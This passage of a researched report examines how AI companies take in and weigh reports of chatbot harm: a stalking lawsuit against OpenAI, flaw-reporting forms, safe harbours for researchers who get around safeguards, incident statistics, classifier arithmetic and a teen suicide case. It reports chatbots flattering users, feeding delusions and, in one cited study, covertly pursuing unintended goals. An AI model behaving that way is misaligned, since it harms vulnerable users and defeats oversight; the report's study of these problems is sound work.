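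The evidence about the August decision is thinner than the complaint suggests. When Doe sued, she had not seen the man's chat logs, and she knew about OpenAI's emails only because he had blind-copied her on them. The email announcing the restoration does not mention the human review she alleges. She also alleges that the reviewer had access to conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". The screenshot showing those titles dates from about September 25, almost four weeks after the decision, so the reviewer may have had less to go on than the complaint implies. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who read exhibits in the case, suspects that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women starves fetuses of oxygen, though he admits he is guessing (*Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, The Volokh Conspiracy,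 2026).

OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on April 8, 2026, 146 days after Doe emailed it in November and 145 days after its own support team replied. If the email and the company's statement are both accurate, the support team answered Doe's notice but it never reached anyone who could act on it. OpenAI did not explain the gap in its first public comment on the suit. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a spokesperson says that the company is reviewing the filing, has suspended the relevant accounts and has kept improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

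A company cannot believe every notice like Doe's, because a vindictive former partner could send a false one to get somebody banned. The account holder has interests too. At a hearing on April 13, OpenAI's lawyers argued that an order barring the man from ChatGPT for any purpose would be too broad and violate free-speech protections. Judge Harold Kahn still ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a further hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, Bloomberg Government reported. Volokh also worries about a court silencing someone who is not there to object, but he points out that OpenAI can choose to cut off a user itself. The Constitution therefore did not prevent the company from acting in November, but it needed someone to open the account and check whether Doe's description was true.

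### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Researchers who look for flaws professionally can write better reports than a frightened member of the public, but they still have trouble delivering them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied to a given flaw. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report.

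The systems differ in almost every respect, as these seven examples show.

| Reporting form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security form | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6 to 9 | 12 to 15 | No |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 | No |
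| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI systems) | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and all three are in the table. Anonymity matters most to employees and to people who fear the user they are reporting. Three of the developers' own four forms in the table accept only reports of vulnerabilities, so they don't suit someone like Brooks. The fourth, OpenAI's content form, would take his complaint, but Longpre and colleagues found no process there for sharing reports with other organisations.

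Flaws that affect several companies' models take more work to report. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to send such flaws, and often they needed to go to several places, each with its own form. Many researchers presumably submit only one report. There is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Responsibility can be unclear even between partners. For example, Microsoft referred Shane Jones to OpenAI about a fault in Microsoft's own product.

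### Short forms and useful reports

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what a good reporting form would include. Reporters wanted a short form, and security researchers warned that too many compulsory questions would put people off, but recipients wanted detail. For example, to reproduce a fault in Claude, Anthropic's staff may need to know the model, the version, the mode, and whether the person used the website or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name.

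A four-question form brings in more reports, but staff then have to write back for missing facts, and a report waiting for a reply is easy to forget. Few people finish a 53-field form, but those who do give staff most of what they need. Outsiders could not answer some questions, such as whether the training data caused the fault.

FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues' own form, tries to get around this by varying the questions. After the opening two, about harm and bad intent, it shows only the fields that fit the answers. Six are compulsory, and a reporter with more time and knowledge can fill in up to 30. (A third opening question asks about child sexual abuse material. A yes stops the ordinary process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime.)

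The academics in the consultation said that a single severity score would hide the harm from sycophancy, which can look minor in any one conversation but be serious across millions of them. This problem bears directly on Brooks. The form now has separate questions about severity for the individual and for society.

At the end, the software turns the answers into a machine-readable file. If the reporter has named a model, it suggests sending the report to the developer, and depending on the type of flaw it may also suggest a security coordinator such as CERT/CC or an incident database. The reporter chooses from dozens of possible recipients, and the software sends the report to those chosen through a direct data connection or an official email address. It can convert the file into the format a recipient already uses. By default it stores nothing, and reporters who prefer to handle delivery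 themselves can download the file without having the software send it.

Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more, staff to sort reports faster, or companies to coordinate better. They tested early versions on security researchers, who filed real flaws they had already found and are much more practised at this than the typical ChatGPT user. FLARE-AI also cannot ensure that anyone reads the reports it delivers. Brooks and Doe both got their messages to OpenAI, and a better form would have helped them only if it had sent those messages to a different team. FLARE-AI does label reports so that a company can direct them to its security, privacy, safeguards or support staff, but the company has to set up that routing and employ people to handle the reports.

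### Disclosure programmes and legal protection

The tool grew out of a broader proposal by Longpre and many of the same co-authors. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, AI company disclosure programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system to distribute reports to everyone affected.

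They want a *safe harbour*, a company's promise not to sue researchers who test its system in good faith and within stated rules. A fuller version also promises not to close their accounts. Researchers need both promises because AI companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and the most convincing way to show that a safeguard fails is to get around it. The legal pressure Jones says he faced at Microsoft suggests why someone might keep quiet.

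Companies and institutions have adopted parts of the proposal. FLARE-AI supplies the standard report and a working version of the distribution system. Progress on broad disclosure programmes has been slower. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of AI flaws, but Longpre and colleagues found that such programmes often exclude misuse and harmful content, and that Anthropic's model safety programme was open only to people it invited. Piao, Li and Woods (2026) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

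Legal protection for researchers still depends largely on each company's goodwill. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output, partly because it thought the obstacles they described came from companies' terms and account bans rather than copyright law. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers only where a company has adopted it.

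A reasonable objection to a very broad safe harbour is that abusers would claim to be researchers. The usual answer is to attach conditions, such as reporting the flaw promptly and not touching other people's data. Those conditions are easier to check when someone reports a security flaw than when, say, a user has spent a week coaxing dangerous instructions out of a chatbot and reported it only after the company banned him.

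### The case against open intake

The strongest practical argument for narrow reporting channels is that open ones fill up with worthless reports. This happened to curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it, and by early 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, then ended the payments. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, and many of the bad reports were long, plausible descriptions, written by a language model, of flaws that did not exist.

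Stenberg had explained in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour or more. At three people and half an hour each, the team would spend about 10 hours for every real vulnerability if 15% of reports were confirmed, and 30 hours if 5% were. The actual time was higher because some reports took hours, and Stenberg also complained that the reports hurt the team's morale. Stopping the payments removed a reason to send junk, and people could still report flaws without being paid.

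FLARE-AI could make this worse, because it makes a bad report as easy to send to a dozen organisations as a good one. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports differing by only a few words in the prompt could flood the system. They suggested software that groups reports by meaning, since a check for exact copies would miss these.

Blocking all automated reports would be a mistake, however. In the autumn of 2025, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a long list of possible faults he had found using AI tools, and the team fixed about 50 of them. His reports were useful because he knew which results deserved attention.

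AI companies have two advantages over curl. First, they can afford to hire people to read reports. If one in 10,000 of a chatbot's 500 million weekly users wrote in each week, and each message took five minutes to read, the company would need about 100 full-time staff, which is not many for a company of that size. Second, they already hold much of the evidence. Curl's volunteers have to work out from a stranger's description whether a fault exists, whereas a user who complains about a conversation can give the company permission to open it. Brooks offered OpenAI his transcripts in his first message to support.

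## Why counts of public reports are hard to read

Suppose a company does read every message about its chatbot and finds that complaints of one kind have tripled in a year. The chatbot may have become more dangerous. But more people may also be using it, or news stories may have prompted people to complain about something they would once have ignored. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

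*Reports = rate of harm × exposure × chance of being reported*

For a chatbot, the rate of harm is the share of conversations that go badly wrong. Exposure is how much people use the system, here the number of conversations. The chance of being reported is the share of harmful conversations that somebody complains or writes about. In this invented example, reports triple while the rate of harm stays the same:

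| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
| Rate of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 | × 2 |
| Chance of being reported | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Public reports | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The developer could truthfully say that a conversation with its chatbot was no riskier than before, but there would still be twice as many harmful conversations.

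A real developer knows its own usage but not the chance that a harm gets reported. In this example, it would see reports triple and usage double, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to explain. Either more press attention or a chatbot that had become 50% more dangerous would explain it. Someone who believes in the product and has just seen a critical news story spread will probably blame the press, and can do so in good faith. A flat count can also mislead. If the rate of harm doubles while usage stays the same, but journalists lose interest and the chance that a harm gets reported halves, the number of reports does not change.

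### The yearly counts

The most widely quoted figures come from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) adds a count of 149 for 2023 and treats the rise as a sign that safety work is falling further behind deployment. The counts cannot show this, though it may be true, because they aren't adjusted for how much AI is used. Incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. During 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 300 million to about 850 million, according to figures in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

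That doesn't show that AI became safer either. The database also covers robotaxis, facial recognition and deepfake scams, and the number of ChatGPT users is a poor measure of how common those are.

Another of Stanford HAI's sources, a survey of business leaders, does have a denominator. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China, and it covers only incidents that companies noticed and were willing to admit.

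The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts many more incidents than the AI Incident Database, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. The monitor's software collects news stories in many languages, whereas human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes the database more reliable but slower to grow. By September 2026, the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. According to its front page, incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. That measure roughly corrects for changes in press attention, but not for changes in how much people use AI. Press attention can even create entries. When the UN's human rights chief called for AI regulation that month, the software recorded his warning as a hazard.

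Editors' choices also affect the count. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, publishes a summary of new entries every three months. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026 and, in the August edition, 148 for May to July. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election had led him to work backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Without those 15, the rise between the two editions shrinks from 37% to 23%. Some entries also concern older events, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters in the list as a measure of how often harm occurred.

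Such caveats tend to disappear when other people repeat the finding. The edition that covered January described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The example comes from *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Sean McGregor, the founder of the database. The paper treats the headline as evidence that the public wants statements of this kind and that a better way of making them is needed.

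### Corrections from public health

Health agencies have the same trouble with counts of disease cases. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the number of known cases depended partly on how many people got tested, and governments had to act anyway. They often worked with broad phases, such as acceleration or decline, which they could identify even when the exact count was wrong. Abraham and colleagues tried this approach on the AI Incident Database, which in October 2025 held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 news reports about them. They studied self-driving cars (75 incidents) and deepfakes (296), and corrected the counts for delay, exposure and media attention.

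Last month's count is always incomplete because some reports arrive late. For self-driving cars, the mean time between an incident and its report was 170 days, but some very late reports raise that mean. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies that half of the reports arrive within about 17 days. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. Epidemiologists correct for such delays by *nowcasting*, which means estimating how many events have happened but have not yet appeared in the data. If the database usually holds only a quarter of a month's incidents by a certain date, four recorded incidents suggest about 16 in all.

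To account for how much each technology was used, the researchers divided the number of car incidents by the miles that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody counts the use of deepfake software, so they used the number of "stars" that people had given eight popular programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. To account for media attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how much of a rise in reports came from public interest. They judged that the bursts of coverage after fatal car crashes were too short to distort the record for long.

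They then sorted each month into one of six phases:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
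| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls keep them fewer and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are few and mild, and controls are working |

A regulator with a small staff might only monitor a problem during the first two phases and send investigators when it reaches the third or fourth.

### The check against California's collision reports

California requires any company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report collisions within ten days, whether or not a journalist notices them. These reports make it possible to test how well press-based counts work.

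The press-based database was a poor guide to the number of collisions reported to the state. Over the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues compared, the database held at most four incidents in any month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. Allowing for a two-month reporting delay raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant, so slow reporting was not the main reason for the mismatch.

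They also assigned each month a phase twice, once from each record. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Using the database, 46 months fell in the first phase because they had no recorded incidents. Using the state's reports, none of them did. A method for detecting abrupt changes found three in the database and five in the state's reports, but only two coincided.

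Part of this is unsurprising, because companies must report minor scrapes to the state, while journalists write about the serious or strange cases. The press record could still be a fair guide to the worst crashes, but this comparison did not test that separately.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while incidents per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incidents therefore reflect more driving rather than worse driving. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least that strong would have appeared by chance about 27% of the time. The data don't indicate that the cars became more dangerous, but they don't establish that the cars became safer either.

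Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone were not enough and that panels of experts should decide on the phase, using the corrected figures and their knowledge of the industry. To illustrate, they read through the car incidents themselves. They left out Teslas, which a human driver supervises, and looked at where the other incidents had happened. From this they could date Waymo's first incident in California to 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise to 2022, and Cruise's departure to the period after an accident in October 2023.

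This falls well short of a test. They describe no independent panel, and they presumably knew the state's figures when they did the reading. They acknowledge that the reading picked out changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how safe the cars were. It also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous. That is probably true of cars most of the time, but early warnings also have to catch bad updates, such as the one that caused ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

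The deepfake results are more encouraging but harder to check, because no mandatory record exists. The corrected series shifts upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. If that is right, the corrections revealed the problem before it showed in the raw counts. GitHub stars, however, measure how many people like a program, not how many misuse it. The final label also depended on human judgement, because the six-phase rules classed the period after March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, and Abraham and colleagues overrode them after seeing no evidence that outside intervention had reduced the underlying risk.

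### Estimating use and harm separately

Chatbot companies do not file reports on how much their products are used, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure and harm separately, using whatever partial sources they can find, and compare two periods. They call a problem *escalating* if exposure and harm per use are both rising, *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, *concentrating* if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and *receding* if both are falling. When the evidence is too weak even for a rough estimate, they call the problem *unclassifiable*.

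Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage those thoughts. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published tests of how well its models respond. The researchers extended those figures to all chatbots and estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number with a harmful or inadequate response grew about 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers class the problem as "mitigating", an awkward label given that 1.6 million more conversations had such a response in 2025 than in 2024.

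All of the improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests of models released from August 2025 onwards. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and nobody knows whether other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their estimates, the probability was 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

The paper also acknowledges a more basic limit on using its method for early warning, which is that it cannot discover a new kind of harm because the analyst has to name the harm first. The method also works poorly for misuse. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable, since attackers do not announce what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

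Counts of public reports can sometimes be partly corrected for changes in public attention. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals it is not supposed to have. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming grew by a factor of only 1.7. If those posts are a fair measure of attention, a factor of about 2.9 remains unexplained, which could reflect heavier use, a higher rate of scheming, or both.

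### What a collection of cases can show

Incident databases show what kinds of harm occur better than they show how often. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 public incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. It attributes 779 mainly to how people deployed, governed or relied on a system, and 196 mainly to a technical failure of the model. The most common specific harm was sexualisation, with 316 cases. In one, students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app. Even if such cases are rare, this one shows developers that safeguards aimed at users' wellbeing can't protect everyone an app may harm.

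The study cannot show that sexualisation is more common than, say, emotional dependence on a chatbot. Fake nudes in a school lead to complaints, police inquiries and news stories, but dependence develops in private and may never produce an event anyone could report. Jiao and colleagues say that their "prevalence" means frequency in public reports. They also treat their findings about causes as provisional. Two people classifying the same incidents reached an agreement score of 0.67 on causes, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions.

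### A hundred copies of one screenshot

All of these methods assume that each report describes a separate event, but often it doesn't. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Many of the entries concerned lawsuits, so a death and the later suit over it could each have added to the total.

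General articles can distort a count even more than duplicates. In the AI Incident Database, the same search matched two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described, and the estimated total rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters on several platforms.

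There is no agreed rule for what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In the yearly total from Atherton's list, a report that automated moderation on the messaging service Discord banned more than 8,000 users by mistake counts once, as does a report that a resident of Indore, India, lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice.

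On social media, a hundred posts repeating one screenshot are one observation. Suppose that one in five screenshots is fake or misleading. If three people each produce their own, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%. One screenshot copied a hundred times still has a one in five chance of being wrong. The copies also prompt other people to look for the same behaviour, which makes further reports of it more likely. Staff who group similar reports also need to avoid merging complaints from five separate victims into one because they sound alike.

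### What makes a single report credible

One good report can establish that a failure exists, and a developer can fix a fault it can confirm without waiting for a trend in reports. The developer can then measure how often the failure occurs by testing the system or examining a sample of conversations.

A report is most useful when somebody else can reproduce what it describes. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, so a careful reporter says how often the behaviour appeared, for example in six attempts out of 20. Anyone with an X account could have checked the first reports about Grok in a minute. Nobody could repeat Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion on demand, but OpenAI could have read the transcripts he offered. A company that insists on reproduction will tend to accept reports of single bad answers and reject reports of harm that builds up slowly.

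A credible report is also specific. It gives the date, the system and version, what happened and who suffered, so the company can look for evidence that would prove it wrong. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft form for serious incidents has an "end date" field but doesn't say whether that means the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also mention that the form could simply let people mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and a report is no less credible for admitting that a date is a guess.

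Independence matters because repeating a report adds no new evidence. The Bellingcat researcher who worked out what Grok would and would not draw in May 2025 added an observation, whereas a person who reposted the Kenyan example did not. Two reports from people in different countries or languages who have never heard of each other deserve more weight than a long thread in which everyone has read the first post.

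Finally, it helps if the person reporting has relevant knowledge, as Gretchen Krueger had from testing OpenAI's model and Shane Jones had as a software engineer. A psychiatrist who sees three patients with the same chatbot-fed delusion knows how unusual that is. The knowledge need not be technical, since Jane Doe could describe her former boyfriend's behaviour without understanding language models.

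## Automated flags, false alarms and the limits of human review

Most harmful conversations are never reported, so AI companies also screen conversations with software. Screening covers people who would never complain, such as someone planning an attack or someone who trusts the chatbot more than anyone else, but it can produce far more warnings than reviewers have time to read.

### How a message becomes a flag

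Screening usually starts with a *classifier*, a program trained on examples that people have given labels such as "threatening" or "harmless". The classifier gives each new message a score, often between 0 and 1, for each kind of harmful content. OpenAI's moderation software, for example, gives separate scores for self-harm, violence and sexual content. The company doing the screening picks a threshold, perhaps 0.8, and the software flags any message that scores higher.

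The company also has to decide what a flag does:

- The software can block the chatbot's reply.
- It can show the user a warning or a helpline number, or move the conversation to a more cautious model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations.
- It can send the conversation to a human reviewer, who may ban the user or recommend telling the police. (Families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting say OpenAI flagged the attacker's account and never reported her, according to Michigan Public (2026).)
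- It can store the flag and do nothing else.

Each of these responses can have its own threshold. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little damage, so a company can do it on weak evidence. A ban or a visit from the police needs much stronger evidence.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in September 2026, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence in a given week. A classifier flags 90% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else. Each reviewer spends ten minutes on a flag and works 40 hours a week. All of these figures except the number of users are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation.

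The classifier flags 1,080 of the people planning violence and 1.2 million people who are not. Checking all of those flags would take about 200,000 hours a week, the work of 5,000 full-time reviewers, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. The classifier is rarely wrong about any one person, but most of its flags are false because people who are not planning violence outnumber those who are by a million to one.

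A company would more likely add a second filter than hire 5,000 people to do this. The filter could be a slower, more expensive model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Classifier alone | With second filter |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 1,080 | 972 |
| False flags | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 0.09% | 7.5% |
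| Review time per week | 200,000 hours | 2,200 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 5,000 | 54 |
| People planning violence who never reach a reviewer | 120 | 228 |

The second filter makes human review feasible, but it discards 108 real cases. The classifier also missed 120, so reviewers never see nearly one in five of the people planning violence. The company would also struggle to find out which cases it had missed. The filter discards almost 1.2 million flags a week, so staff who checked the discards at random would read about 11,000 for each real case they found.

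These results depend heavily on three of the assumptions. The first is that the classifier and the second filter make different mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a realistic crime novel, the second filter may well flag it too, and then far more than 1% of the false flags will remain.

The base rate matters just as much, and nobody knows what it is. If ten users in a million were planning violence instead of one, the share of correct flags among those reaching reviewers would rise from 7.5% to 45% with the same software.

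The example assumes one decision per user per week, but classifiers usually judge individual messages. If each user sends 25 messages a week and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it will produce 30 million false flags a week, which would take 125,000 reviewers to check. A classifier with a low error rate in tests on single messages can therefore still produce too many false flags to be useful in practice.

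### When most of the flags are right

Some kinds of trouble are much more common than planned violence. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning (the figure Mengesha and colleagues used), and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so the percentages should not be added together. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was roughly 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million.

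The next table applies the invented classifier to OpenAI's percentages, again with 1.2 billion users and assuming the percentages have not changed since 2025.

| | Planning violence (assumed) | Signs of psychosis or mania | Signs of suicidal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 0.0001% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| People | 1,200 | 840,000 | 1.8 million |
| True flags | 1,080 | 756,000 | 1.62 million |
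| False flags | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Precision | 0.09% | 39% | 57% |
| Reviewers needed | 5,000 | 8,100 | 11,700 |

More than half of the flags for suicidal planning are correct, but checking them would take more than twice as many reviewers as checking the flags for violence. Even a second filter that removed every false flag and kept every true one would leave enough work for 6,750 reviewers.

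Human review is therefore a poor main defence against a problem this common, so most of the protection has to come from how the chatbot responds. People can still review the most urgent cases if the software can identify them.

OpenAI's percentages also need some caution, because they are subject to the same arithmetic. OpenAI explains in a footnote that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of users would produce a figure above 0.07% even if no user had psychosis. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, but it does not give the detector's error rate.

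Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates. OpenAI also warned that future figures may not be comparable with these, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the problem was growing. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, relays a more general caution from Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, that companies tend to publish the results that make them look good. OpenAI does deserve some credit for publishing an estimate of half a million users with signs of psychosis or mania, which is not obviously flattering.

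### What reviewers can do

Large technology companies employ thousands of reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said about 15,000 people review content for its platforms. Much less is known about staffing at AI companies, beyond xAI's safety group of two or three people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees but do not report how many reviewers the company has.

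Review is limited by reading time as well as by the number of reviewers. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 2,500 words in ten minutes, or about a quarter of one percent of Brooks's conversation. The reviewer has to rely on software to select the right passages.

People are also worse at finding things that rarely turn up. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading conversations is a different task, but reviewers probably read less carefully after a run of false flags. In the example with the second filter, there are about 12 false flags for every true one.

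Even careful expert reviewers disagree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 of its models' replies in serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people answering at random would agree half the time. The clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies, not how much danger users were in, which may be easier or harder to judge. Still, a company should not expect its reviewers to agree on every borderline case.

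### The flags in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI that August, represented by the Tech Justice Law Project and Edelson PC, which also represents Jane Doe. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* contains the most detailed public figures on how a company's moderation software scored one person's messages.

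According to the lawyers, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. It gave 181 of them a confidence score above 50%, and 23 a score above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A photo that Adam uploaded shortly before his death, which related directly to his plans, scored 0%. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could have ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, but chose not to do so for suicide and self-harm.

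It is not clear that OpenAI's software flagged these messages at the time. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, quotes the same figures from the original complaint, so the lawyers had them before they could have used the court to obtain OpenAI's internal records. The lawyers did have Adam's chats, and they may have run them through the moderation software that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the figures are still important because they show what OpenAI's software could detect, but they don't show what OpenAI had on record while Adam was alive.

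The percentages are also easy to misread. OpenAI has warned developers in its documentation against treating such scores as probabilities, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of the messages with that score come from people in danger. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's claim that the software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. But OpenAI estimates that only about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of the time on ordinary traffic.

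In a court response on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, saying the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that for several years before using it he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

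OpenAI and the lawyers for Adam's family disagree less about detection than about what should have happened next. If ChatGPT did direct Adam to help more than 100 times, it detected signs that something was wrong more than 100 times. OpenAI treats the referrals as evidence that its safeguards worked, while the family's lawyers argue that so many warnings should have led to something other than another referral.

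The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses outright to supply copyrighted text and ask why it did not treat suicide at least as strictly. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone who cannot get a book's text loses very little, while someone in crisis may be worse off if the only thing they are talking to suddenly stops answering. That risk is a reason to be careful about ending conversations, but a weak reason not to have a person review them. Still, the earlier arithmetic shows that OpenAI could not have done so for every user with a few flags.

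No court has decided who is right. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped Brooks's lawsuit with about a dozen others that allege that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026; Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). That August, a second judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and the families were still fighting the company in court on December 1 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

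### Why a threshold for single messages misses a trend

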